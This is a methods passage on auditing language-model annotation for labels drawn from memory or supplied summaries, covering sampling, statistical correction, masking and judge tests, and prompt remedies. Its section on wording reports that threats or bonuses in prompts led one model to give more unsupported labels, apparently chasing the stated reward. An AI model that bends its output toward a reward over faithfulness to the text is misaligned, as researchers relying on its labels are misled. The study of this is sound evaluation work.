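Screening reviewers by their agreement with the model would be a mistake in a study of summary bleeding, because it could remove the people who had noticed the problem. The project *Auto-Features* (2026), which labels car features in adverts, came close to screening this way. Its researchers scored 44 annotator identities against a language model's labels and removed two that agreed with it poorly. They checked all 30 affected records by hand and found that the annotators had misunderstood the task. One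 had linked the word "alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. But the researchers replaced the records with the model's own labels, and agreement between humans and the model then rose slightly, from a kappa of 0.687 to 0.693.

#### Measuring and settling disagreement

Percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. If a careful reviewer finds two errors in 200 labels and a careless one passes every label, they agree 99 per cent of the time, but their kappa is zero.

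Reviewers agree less when they have more options. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, two annotators agreed on 84 per cent of items when there were two possible answers (a kappa of 0.68) and 68 per cent when there were five (0.54). An audit should therefore report agreement separately for whether a label lacks support and for which error code applies. If reviewers agree on the first but not the second, the overall error rate can be reliable, but the split between memory and over-reading is only rough.

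Both figures should come from the answers that reviewers gave before any discussion. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how 284 papers on text generation reported their human evaluations. Only about half gave the evaluation guidelines or justified what the evaluation measured. They recommend reporting the level of agreement and how the researchers resolved disagreements, though they say an agreement figure may be unnecessary when reviewers settle everything by discussion. For summary bleeding, the figure is still worth reporting, because reviewers can spread outside knowledge during discussion as well as correct mistakes.

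Their study is a useful model for training. Five people practiced for three weeks, compared answers and discussed the differences before they started annotating. One of the lead researchers later checked 105 of the papers the other annotators had annotated.

During discussion, reviewers should not accept "but everyone knows she's a singer" as an argument. If both can point to words in the passage and still disagree, a third person can decide, or the researchers may need to clarify the codebook.

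### How many texts to review

The following example shows how much an ordinary random sample can miss. The figures are hypothetical, except for GPT-5.6 Luna's 17 per cent rate for occupations.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 texts. Of these, 5,000 name a famous person and contain too little information to determine the label, and the model mislabels 17 per cent of them, or 850 texts. Assume that it makes no such errors elsewhere. A random sample of 200 texts from the whole corpus will contain about 10 from this group, and so about 1.7 errors, while a random sample of 200 from this group alone will contain about 34 errors.

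| | 200 from the whole corpus | 200 from the risky group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 1.7 | 34 |
| Chance that the sample contains none | 18% | Practically zero |
| Highest plausible number of errors if reviewers find none | 1,500 of 100,000 texts | 75 of 5,000 texts |

With 34 errors in 200 texts, the estimated rate is 17 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 200) ≈ 0.05

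so the true rate is probably between 12 and 22 per cent, or roughly 600 to 1,100 texts.

The last row of the table uses the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of drawing *n* sound items in a row is (1 − rate)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when the rate is about 3/*n*. For 200 items, the limit is 1.5 per cent, or 1,500 texts in the whole corpus. If all of them were in the risky group, the model would be mislabelling 30 per cent of that group even though the reviewers had found no errors.

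Reviewers' mistakes can matter more than the sample size. If they miss half of the 34 errors, they will report a rate of 8.5 per cent, give or take 4 points. The true rate of 17 per cent will be well outside that range, because the margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. False alarms distort the measured rate more where real errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct labels will add about eight false errors to the 34 real ones in the risky sample, and about ten to the random sample, which has fewer than two real errors.

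Researchers still need to sample the rest of the corpus, because they can be wrong about where the risk is. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) uses both kinds of sample to check model judges of simulated user messages. Its annotators reviewed one set of difficult cases, including ones on which two model judges had disagreed, and another set drawn in natural proportions. Hard cases help researchers find errors and learn what causes them, but their error rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole corpus unless the researchers know how likely each text was to be selected.

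### Correcting later results

Once reviewers have measured the errors, researchers can correct their results without relabelling every text. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which does this by combining a model's labels for all documents with expert labels for a sample.

The correction is worth making even when the model's labels are fairly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals from a later analysis contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. The errors were uneven, so they did not cancel out. Summary bleeding is uneven in the same way, since it affects famous people but not others.

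In simplified form, each reviewed text gets a corrected value:

corrected value = model's label + (reviewer's label − model's label) / chance of review

Texts that nobody reviewed keep the model's label. Suppose the label is 1 if a text states an occupation and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, reviewers checked 200 of the 5,000 risky texts, so each had a 4 per cent chance of review. For the Crow passage, the model's label is 1 and the reviewer's is 0, so the corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.04, or −24. That value makes no sense for a single text, but it works in the total, where each error found subtracts 25, one for itself and 24 for similar texts that nobody checked. Thirty-four errors subtract 850, so if the model had counted 60,000 texts with a stated occupation, the corrected count would be 59,150.

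The full method trains a second model to predict the expert labels from the language model's labels and other information, then corrects those predictions in the same way. Poor predictions don't bias the final estimate in large samples, though better ones make it more precise.

To estimate the total number of errors from a reviewed sample, every text must have a known, nonzero chance of review. Reviewing only the risky group gives the other 95,000 texts no chance, so the estimate assumes they contain no errors. A random sample of 200 of those texts would fix this, but each would represent 475 texts, so a single error found there would add 475 to the estimated total. A larger sample would make the estimate more stable. Automated flags can help choose texts for review, provided that unflagged texts also have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

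Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one set of 500 texts about misinformation, the model's labels were 78 per cent accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated from them was off by 9 percentage points on average. With 100 expert labels, the correction removed almost all of this bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value 96 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. The corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 points, against 5.0 with the 100 expert labels alone, so the model's labels helped only a little. The method corrects only totals and statistical relationships, so individual labels may still be wrong.

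Egami and colleagues warn that the result depends on accurate expert labels, so knowledge shared by the reviewer and the model is a serious problem. If the reviewer also writes "entertainment" for the Crow passage, the difference between the two labels is zero and the correction removes nothing. If reviewers miss half of the 34 errors this way, the correction removes 425 texts instead of 850. Reviewing ten times as many texts would only narrow the interval around the same wrong number, making it look more trustworthy.

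## Checks that can be automated

Automated tests can cover far more labels than human reviewers can. Some also show what caused a label, which a reviewer can only infer. But each test checks for something narrower than summary bleeding, so a researcher needs to know what a positive result proves.

### Removing the passage

The simplest test is to withhold the target text, give the model only the name or title, and ask for the same label, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. If the model answers "entertainment" for "Sheryl Crow" alone, it could have labelled the garden passage from memory, though this doesn't prove that it did.

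Wang and Song's audit shows how large the difference can be. The middle column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of famous people each model recognised by how often it then gave the right occupation.

| Model | Right occupation from the name alone | Occupation filled in from memory when the text lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 91% | 0% |
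| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 90% | 17% |

The test would flag about nine in ten famous people for every model, so it is useless for estimating an error rate.

A model can also give the right answer by guessing. More than half of the audit's famous people work in film, television or music, so a model that always answered "entertainment" would often be right. Models can also be wrong about whom they recognise. Gemini reported knowing a specific real person for 20 per cent of made-up names, and GPT for about 15 per cent. Researchers should therefore include some made-up names in the test to see how often the model answers without real knowledge.

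A negative result is more informative than a positive one. If a model can't supply an occupation from the name alone, the label probably didn't come from memory, unless something else in the passage identified the person. The test needs only one call per name, so a researcher can run it on everyone in a corpus and concentrate the more demanding tests on the people whose occupations the model supplied.

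The same approach works for supplied context if the researcher removes the passage and keeps the summary. If a model rates the conflict in Edith and Harold's tea scene as 3 without seeing the scene, the summary is enough to produce that rating.

### Changing the name and comparing labels

To find out whether a name did affect a label, the researcher changes the name and nothing else:

1. Label the original passage.
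2. In a fresh conversation, label a copy with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" instead of the name.
3. Flag the item if the two labels differ.
4. For a sample of items, label the original passage again in another fresh conversation.

The last step shows how often labels change by chance. Suppose 4 per cent of labels change when the prompt stays the same and 12 per cent change when the name is removed. The name then accounts for roughly 8 percentage points. Unlike the name-only test, a difference like that provides evidence that names affect the labels.

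Wang and Song call their version of this test a consistency check. It compares the labels for the original and masked texts and uses the label for the masked text whenever they differ.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 6.3% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| False alarms on texts that supported the label | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the original labels | 98.5% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
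| Accuracy after the check | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The check needs two calls per item instead of one, but a researcher who only wants more accurate labels can send the masked text alone. The final label is always the masked one, because when the two labels agree it makes no difference which one the researcher keeps. The unmasked call is needed only for the flag, which shows how much the names matter. Wang and Song recommend running both calls on a diagnostic sample when the labels will inform important decisions about people.

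#### What causes the flags

The check flagged 12.5 per cent of GPT's items, but most of those flags probably have a cause other than labelling from memory. It also flagged some items from Claude and Gemini, which never took an occupation, age or country from memory.

The likely cause is gender, which all three models sometimes inferred from first names. Wang and Song don't break the flags down by field, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. A quarter of the texts in the main labelling task lacked the information for any label, and GPT assigned a gender in 32 per cent of those, or 8 per cent of all the texts. GPT's 359 unsupported occupations, ages and countries for famous people affected less than 2 per cent of the 19,604 texts, even if each came from a different text.

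Most of the remaining flags probably come from texts that indicated gender through pronouns. GPT labelled gender correctly in 85.9 per cent of these texts when it saw the name and in all of them when it didn't. Gemini's figures fit the same explanation. It assigned a gender in 6.6 per cent of the texts that didn't indicate one, which is 1.65 per cent of all texts, and the check flagged 1.6 per cent of its items. The match may be partly coincidence, since the check seems to have covered the job applicants' notes as well.

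Researchers should count flags separately for each field and for famous people. The audit's rates combine famous names with about four times as many control names, which dilutes any effect of memory.

Replacing a name with a control name, as the audit did, can show more than replacing it with a placeholder. If the label "entertainment" disappears when "Sheryl Crow" becomes "Sheryl Dalton", the model was relying on information about the singer from its training. If the label "woman" remains for "Sheryl Dalton" but disappears for "[PERSON]", the model was relying on the first name.

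#### When the comparison misleads

An unchanged label doesn't rule out that the model relied on its memory, because it may still recognise a passage from a famous novel by its plot or wording after the names are removed. The audit's short texts had no such clues, so the check probably works better on them than it would on real documents.

A label can also change because masking damaged the passage. If "[PERSON]" replaces both Edith and Harold, the passage no longer shows who passed the sugar to whom. Numbered placeholders avoid that problem.

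### Changing the summary

To test whether supplied context affects a rating, the researcher keeps the passage fixed and changes the summary. For the tea scene, the original summary says that Edith poisons Harold's tea in chapter nine, and an altered version could say that she buys him a bicycle. If repeated runs consistently give a conflict rating of 3 with the original summary and 1 with the altered one, the sentence about poison affected the rating.

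Altering one sentence of the summary is more precise than removing the whole summary. Removal also takes away the fact that the two are married, so the researcher wouldn't know which information had mattered. Running the passage without any summary is still useful because it gives the label a strict codebook would require.

A changed label isn't always an error, since the codebook may let the summary explain what a pronoun refers to.

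Averages can hide the effect of added context. The audit's sentence about meeting a celebrity at an airport raised GPT's leadership ratings for uninformative notes but lowered them for informative ones. If there were equal numbers of each, the average would fall by only 0.03 points, and the sentence would look harmless. A better check is to count how many individual labels change, separately for passages with strong and weak evidence.

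Strong evidence doesn't always prevent the effect. The same airport sentence raised GPT's estimate of an applicant's income by 0.14 on a 0–3 scale, even though the note described the income as modest.

### Checking quotations

If the codebook requires an evidence span, a program can search for those words in the passage. Minor differences shouldn't count as failures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept three kinds of match:

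- exact, where every character is the same
- normalised, where only capitals, symbols or formatting differ
- elided, where the quotation has an ellipsis in the middle

Allowing for formatting differences can greatly increase the number of matches. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 45 per cent matched exactly and another 24 per cent matched after normalisation. Ellipses need more caution, because "She is … a doctor" could come from "She is not a doctor."

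If the quoted words aren't in the passage, the model reworded them, invented them or found them elsewhere. The program should also search the summary, since a match there is good evidence that the model used it. Finding the words in the passage proves only that the quotation is genuine. For example, "Sheryl Crow" appears in the garden passage, but it doesn't support "entertainment".

The researcher therefore also has to check whether the quotation supports the label. Zhang and colleagues measured how often 14 models passed each check. They had the models answer 222 synthetic questions about medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Four of the models show the range of results.

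| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

A program that only searched the source for the quoted words would find almost nothing wrong with Opus 5's answers. In most of the model's failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim because it had added a detail. For example, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" and quoted a passage about aspirin that didn't mention when to start.

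A source can support a claim even when the quotation given for it is inadequate. Zhang and colleagues had a model search for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that each system had read. When they included the claims for which it found support, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. Most of the failures came from quoting too little. An annotation check should therefore cover the whole passage before it counts an error. The problem may be smaller for annotation, because a label like "science" contains fewer details than a sentence of medical advice.

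A model's explanation of its label cannot replace this check. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), six models marked errors in machine-written reports and propaganda techniques in news articles, and gave a reason for each annotation. The researchers reviewed 216 of these annotations without knowing which model had produced them, and judged 49.5 per cent of the annotations and 50.5 per cent of the reasons fully correct. The tasks were hard, since only 45 per cent of crowd workers' annotations on the reports passed the same kind of review, and newer models may do better. But even a correct explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its label.

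### Asking another model to judge

For large datasets, another model often checks whether a passage supports a label. It takes the passage, the codebook entry and the label, and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information".

The last option is essential for finding summary bleeding, because the garden passage neither supports nor contradicts "entertainment". It also needs a clear definition. According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of the encyclopedic knowledge stored in a language model, a judge without an explicit rule confuses evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence that refutes it. The study's judge prompt includes the rule and three worked examples.

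#### How well judges perform

Studies usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real errors the judge catches and the share of sound items it accepts. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could detect any hallucination in each of 192 summaries of conversations between people and AI assistants. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 57 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and on how the prompt defined hallucination.

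The models did better on the type of error closest to summary bleeding, where a summary adds an outside explanation, such as a definition or a correction based on general knowledge. GPT-5 scored 72.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.2 per cent. Both scores are well above chance but too low to trust a model's verdict on a single label.

A newer model did only slightly better on a different test. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims that people had already checked against documents. A claim counted as unsupported if the document didn't establish it, even if it was true. Astra's balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets, was 73.8 per cent. It accepted 14.1 per cent of the unsupported claims, or 13.1 per cent at a higher reasoning setting.

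The study's other figures imply that Astra also rejected about 27 per cent of the supported claims. False alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real errors in a dataset where errors are rare. The table applies both rates to two imaginary datasets.

| | 10,000 labels, 2% unsupported | 1,000 labels from a risky group, 17% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported labels | 200 | 170 |
| Unsupported labels flagged | 172 | 146 |
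| Sound labels flagged | about 2,600 | about 220 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 6% | 40% |

Judges may make fewer mistakes on simple labels than on the longer claims in that test, but it still makes sense to use them first on the texts most at risk.

Balanced accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge, because the share of unsupported claims a judge accepts matters more for finding summary bleeding. Do Rosario and Atef also tested Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a verdict without writing text. Its balanced accuracy was 73.3 per cent, almost the same as Astra's, but it accepted 23.2 per cent of the unsupported claims.

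Showing the judge a few similar examples before it scores each label can improve error detection. *Detecting Errors in AI-Generated Annotations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that judges tend to be confidently wrong where the errors are. Its method, SAGE, supplies such examples and consistently improved error detection in text generation, image captioning and classification. For summary bleeding, someone should check the examples first. If they are all singers whom a model labelled "entertainment" from memory, they will probably make the judge more likely to accept the same mistake.

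#### When the judge knows the answer too

A judge may accept the label "entertainment" because it was also trained on text about Sheryl Crow. Models can assess a claim without seeing any evidence. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that would use a model's internal signals to assess, for example, whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. That is useful for checking facts, but an annotation judge has to decide whether the passage supports the label. No one seems to have measured how often annotation judges assess whether the label is true instead.

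Using a different model as the judge solves only part of the problem. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of annotation by language models, obtained better results when one model criticised another's labels than when a model criticised its own. The paper suggests that models tend to favour their own output. But a different model may have learned the same fact, and all three models in Wang and Song's audit recognised the great majority of the famous people.

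A better safeguard is to give the judge the masked passage, so that it has to decide whether "[PERSON] likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" supports the label "entertainment". The researcher can test the judge in the same way as the annotator, by showing it the same passage and label once with the name Sheryl Crow and once with the name Laura Bennett. If the judge accepts the label only for Crow, it is relying on memory.

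### Comparing several models

Disagreement between models is a useful sign that a text is difficult. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models. For two of the studies, they also asked specialists to label 20 texts each, half that the models agreed on most and half that they agreed on least. The specialists agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the first group and 60 per cent on the second.

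This test used only 40 texts and five specialists, but its result fits the larger pattern in the study. The models also disagreed more on texts that divided the three researchers, who labelled all the samples themselves. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that disagreement often reflects an ambiguous text or codebook, and they recommend using it to choose texts for human review.

Summary bleeding can make models disagree even when the text is clear. On the garden passage, for example, only GPT answers from memory. In the audit, comparing the three models would have caught all 359 of GPT's unsupported labels for famous people, because the other two always abstained.

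But reviewing only the most disputed texts could miss this kind of error. Nakamura and colleagues measure disagreement between two possible labels as

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the share of models that choose one of the labels. The result is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. If one model out of 13 answers from memory and the other 12 abstain, it is 2 × 1/13 × 12/13, or about 0.14. Texts that divided the human coders averaged about 0.25, so the Crow passage would rank below many ambiguous texts. A researcher should search separately for items where one model gives a definite label and most of the others abstain.

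The comparison fails when all the models share the same memory. If every model answers "entertainment", there is no disagreement to detect, and a majority vote will confirm the error. Running the same model several times has the same weakness. The comparison can also miss errors from supplied context, since every model receives the same summary.

When a model disagrees with human reference labels, a small additional test can help to separate difficult tasks from faults in the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, have two new annotators label a sample under the model's instructions. For each type of error, they estimate the part caused by the task as

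task-related error = model's error rate × humans' error rate / (humans' error rate + model's error rate)

If the model is wrong on 12 per cent of items and the new annotators on 4 per cent, the formula attributes 3 percentage points to the task and 9 to the model. This division is crude, because even if people and the model made errors equally often, the formula would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model.

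It can also make summary bleeding look like a difficult task if the new annotators recognise the singer too. Giving them masked passages would prevent this.

### One label through all five tests

GPT-5.6 Luna's label for the garden passage shows how the tests can conflict. In the table, the results for the masked name and the other models follow from the audit, and the rest are made up.

| Test | Result | What it shows |
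|---|---|---|
| Name without the passage | "Entertainment" | GPT could have answered from memory |
| Passage with the name masked | "Cannot determine" | The name affected the label |
| Quotation: is it in the passage? | Yes, "Sheryl Crow" | The quotation is genuine |
| Quotation: does it support the label? | No | The name doesn't state an occupation |
| Judge with the original passage | "Supported" | The judge accepts the label, but may know the singer too |
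| Judge with the masked passage | "Not enough information" | The judge finds no support apart from the name |
| Other models | Claude and Gemini choose "cannot determine" | GPT is the only one to supply an occupation |

These results aren't equally informative, so counting them as votes would be a mistake. The genuine quotation and the judge's "supported" are both compatible with an answer from memory, even though they seem to favour the label. The result for the masked passage is the strongest evidence because only the name changed. If GPT gives "entertainment" again when it sees the original passage, chance is an unlikely explanation. Under the codebook, a name isn't evidence of an occupation, so the item should go to a reviewer as a probable memory error.

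If Claude and Gemini had also answered "entertainment", comparing the models would have missed the error, but masking could still have exposed it. Masking would probably change nothing for the tea scene, because Edith and Harold are invented and don't appear in any model's training data. The models might also all give that scene a conflict rating of 3, since they all read about the poison, so the researcher would have to change the summary.

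## Reducing the errors with prompts, masking and grounding

Most ways of reducing summary bleeding change the model's input. The easiest add or remove a sentence in the prompt, and the hardest require retraining the model or access to its internal scores. The table lists them in rough order of effort.

| Measure | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pressure to answer | The prompt no longer rewards guessing | None |
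| Define the permitted evidence | The model has a rule for what to ignore and when to abstain | A few sentences |
| Namesake reminder | Separates the person in the text from the famous one | 28 words per prompt |
| Quote before labelling | The model looks for evidence before it chooses | Longer answers |
| Worked examples | Show cases where the remembered answer is wrong | Writing and testing them |
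| Name masking | Removes the cue for recall | Software, and checking its output |
| Change of model | Some models abstain more reliably | Validating the new model |
| Context-aware decoding | Favours answers that the passage makes more likely | An open model, and two or three times the computing |
| Further training | Rewards answers that follow the passage | Training data and computing |

### Wording that makes the problem worse

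An instruction meant to improve quality can increase labelling from memory. In their audit, Wang and Song added one of three messages to the standard prompt. The first asked the model to work as fast as possible. The second said that its labels would be checked against expert labels and that "Annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project." The third offered a bonus for every specific label but nothing for "cannot determine".

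The table shows the effect on GPT-5.6 Luna when the text lacked the information. The first three columns give how much more often the model chose the remembered label for a famous name than for a made-up one, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of all names for which it correctly left gender undetermined.

| Added message | Occupation | Age bracket | Country | Gender left undetermined |
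|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 | 67.7% |
| Speed | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 57.7% |
| Threat | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 49.8% |
| Bonus | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 51.2% |

The standard prompt already included the obvious remedy, an instruction to "Use only information that the text states or clearly implies" and otherwise to choose "cannot determine". GPT's 17.0 points remained even with this instruction. The audit included no prompt without it, so we don't know how much it helped.

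The effect of the bonus is easy to understand, because the prompt offered a reward for the wrong answer. The effect of the threat is more surprising, because that prompt required accuracy, but it didn't define accuracy. If the experts recorded each person's real occupation, memory would be a good way to match them, since GPT gave the right occupation for about 91 per cent of the famous people it recognised. Suppose the experts recorded the real occupation with probability *p* and otherwise chose "cannot determine". An answer from memory would match theirs with probability 0.91*p*, and an abstention with probability 1 − *p*, so the answer from memory is more likely to match when *p* is above about 0.52.

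Nobody knows whether GPT does anything like this calculation. The gender results suggest a broader effect, because the threat also made GPT abstain less often on made-up names, where there was no real person to recall facts about. Models also react differently to these messages. The bonus raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's correct abstentions on gender from 86.3 to 92.9 per cent. On occupation, age and country, Claude and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed within 0.1 points of zero with either message.

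The threat increased GPT's unsupported labels for famous people from 359 to 617. Of these, 603 were true, so fact-checking would still miss almost all of them.

Researchers should therefore remove threats, bonuses and general appeals to accuracy from their prompts. Wang and Song recommend that any prompt that mentions accuracy define it as faithfulness to the text and not penalise abstention. For example, the prompt could include the sentence "A label is accurate only if the text supports it." The audit didn't test such a definition, but it is very easy to add.

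### Saying what counts as evidence

Model developers publish advice on getting models to rely only on a supplied text. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for Claude users, recommends explicitly allowing the model to say "I don't know" and telling it to use only the documents provided. The guide gives no measurements of how well either works.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a blanket instruction like "do not infer" can stop the model from doing simple arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends asking the model to make deductions from the text without using outside information. For the passage about Marie Curie cycling home, "do not infer" might lead the model to omit the label "parent", which follows from "her daughter".

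Yet the same guide includes a sample prompt for strict grounding that forbids the model to use common sense and tells it not to "assume or infer from the provided facts". This prompt suits a codebook that accepts only explicit statements but would contradict one that also accepts implied evidence.

Google Cloud also recommends putting prohibitions at the end of a complex prompt, because Gemini may drop them if they come too early. Another suggestion is to split a task into two steps, verifying that the information exists and then answering. An annotator could first ask whether the text shows what work the person does, and ask for the occupation only if it does.

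Extra steps may not help every model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome usually work better with that model than prompts that prescribe a long process. Törnberg warns that a prompt is tailored to the model used to develop it. He advises researchers to validate the labels after finalising the prompt, on texts they did not use to improve it.

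#### How much wording can help

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how prompt wording affects GPT-3.5's answers. In one example, the passage states only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the question is whether he founded Microsoft. GPT-3.5 answered "yes", which is true but has no support in the passage.

For a larger test, they used 113 multiple-choice questions about the news, each with documents from a web search and an "I don't know" option. For 50 of the questions, the documents did not contain the answer. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" for those 50.

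| Prompt | Correct "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 30.6% |
| Question ends with "based on the given text" | 65.3% |
| Separate instruction to use the text | 81.6% |
| Passage presented as something Bob said; question asks for Bob's opinion | 83.3% |
| Bob's opinion and a separate instruction | 87.8% |

None of these prompts made GPT-3.5 miss an answer that was in the documents. Zhou and colleagues chose the "Bob" wording because a question about someone's opinion makes the reader check what that person said, whereas a factual question encourages the reader to answer from memory.

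The test only partly resembles summary bleeding. The news was more recent than GPT-3.5's training data, so most of the model's wrong answers were probably guesses rather than memories. Asking for Bob's opinion also complicates annotation, because it could lead the model to give the label the researcher wants to avoid. If Bob says that Sheryl Crow keeps a vegetable garden, he may well believe that she is a singer.

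Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found smaller gains from stronger wording. They gave six open models passages that contradicted well-known facts. Their ordinary prompt already included an instruction to answer from the passage. A stricter instruction to follow the passage even against the models' own knowledge raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3 on one dataset and from 63.6 to 64.8 on another. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

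### A reminder about namesakes

The simplest remedy that worked completely in the audit was a short reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a well-known public figure. It continued, "They are not that figure: label only what the text says about this person."

With the reminder, GPT's remembered occupations, ages and countries fell to zero, and so did the remembered occupations in the job applicants' notes. Accuracy on these three fields stayed at 99 per cent or higher when the text stated the answer. The reminder may succeed where the general instruction failed because it gives a reason why the remembered facts don't apply.

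On texts that indicated gender through pronouns, it lowered GPT's accuracy in labelling gender from 85.9 to 77.7 per cent. Wang and Song attribute the drop to excessive caution, but this appears to be only part of the explanation. Wrong abstentions rose from 8.0 to 11.2 per cent, which accounts for 3.2 of the 8.2 points. The remaining 5 points must come from wrong labels. Claude lost only 0.2 points, and Gemini stayed at 100 per cent.

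The reminder's claim that the person is not the famous one is often false outside an experiment. In a newspaper archive, most articles that mention Sheryl Crow are about the singer. A safer version might be "Whether or not this person is well known, label only what the text says about them." That wording is appropriate for any text, but it might work less well without the denial, so a researcher would have to test it.

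### Quoting before labelling

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Copying out the evidence first therefore lets the quoted words influence the label, instead of being picked afterwards to justify it. The order may matter less for models that reason privately before answering, since they may settle on a label before writing either part.

For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends having the model extract word-for-word quotations before it answers, and write "No relevant quotes found" if there are none. It also suggests having the model check its draft answer by looking for a quotation to support each claim and withdrawing any claim that has none.

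The main drawback of quotations is longer output. A label is one or two words, so a 15-word quotation makes each answer many times longer and adds 1.5 million words across 100,000 passages. Some services reduce the expense. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, doesn't charge output tokens for the quoted text, although it may use more input tokens.

There is little evidence that quoting reduces summary bleeding, and requiring quotations doesn't prevent unsupported labels. In *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026), a language model annotated about 57,600 prompts from software projects, with evidence spans for some of the labels. An expert checked 100 of the annotated prompts and found recurring errors, including labels with no basis in the text, such as an invented language or subject area.

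Accuracy was 98.5 per cent for prompting techniques, which required evidence spans, and 60.4 per cent for the type of output requested. The evidence spans may not explain the difference, because the model chose the techniques from a list of 12 but had to describe the output type in its own words, which is harder.

The prompt should also state that a name is not evidence of an occupation, or the model could simply quote "Sheryl Crow".

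### Worked examples that memory gets wrong

Worked examples can make a model rely more or less on memory, depending on which ones the researcher chooses. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages in which they had replaced the true answer with a false one. Some prompts also included up to 16 worked examples similar to the question. They then calculated how often the model gave the original answer, counting only responses that gave either the original or the replacement.

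| Worked examples in the prompt | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2% |
| Ordinary passages with true answers | 53.3% |
| Altered passages with false answers | 7.0% |
| Altered passages, plus Bob's opinion and an instruction | 3.0% |

Ordinary examples made the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can answer questions about well-known facts without reading the passages, so the examples never show that reading is necessary.

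Annotation prompts can easily have the same flaw. An example text that describes Crow as a singer, labelled "entertainment", is correct, but a model could produce the same label from memory. An example in which she is a plumber shows that the text takes priority. The garden passage, labelled "cannot determine", shows what to do when the text lacks the answer. The altered examples in this experiment covered only contradicted facts, which current models handle well, so the garden example is probably more useful for annotation.

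### Masking names

Name masking is closely related to entity substitution, which replaces a name with another name instead of a placeholder. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues used substitution in 2021 to create passages that contradicted known facts, and by 2023 other researchers had proposed using it to reduce the assumptions that models attach to names.

In the audit, Wang and Song replaced each person's name with "[PERSON]" and any second famous name with "[OTHER PERSON]". GPT's remembered labels fell to zero, as they did with the reminder. This is expected, because without the names, the texts about the famous person and the made-up one are identical, so the model can't treat them differently.

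Masking did not harm the other labels, and accuracy on stated occupations, ages and countries remained at 99 per cent or higher. With first names masked, the models relied on pronouns to label gender where the text had them, and accuracy on those texts rose to 100 per cent for all three models, from 85.9 per cent for GPT and 92.8 per cent for Claude.

#### Where masking doesn't work

Masking is unsuitable when the label depends on the name. A model can't identify who is speaking or match a mention to a database entry if the names are missing. Wang and Song also rule out masking for studies of what names convey, such as gender or ethnic background.

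Sometimes the researcher needs the names only after the labeling is done. For example, a researcher comparing how often newspapers mention the jobs of actors and politicians can have the model label masked articles and keep a separate list of which placeholder stands for whom. Once the labels are final, the researcher puts the names back into the dataset.

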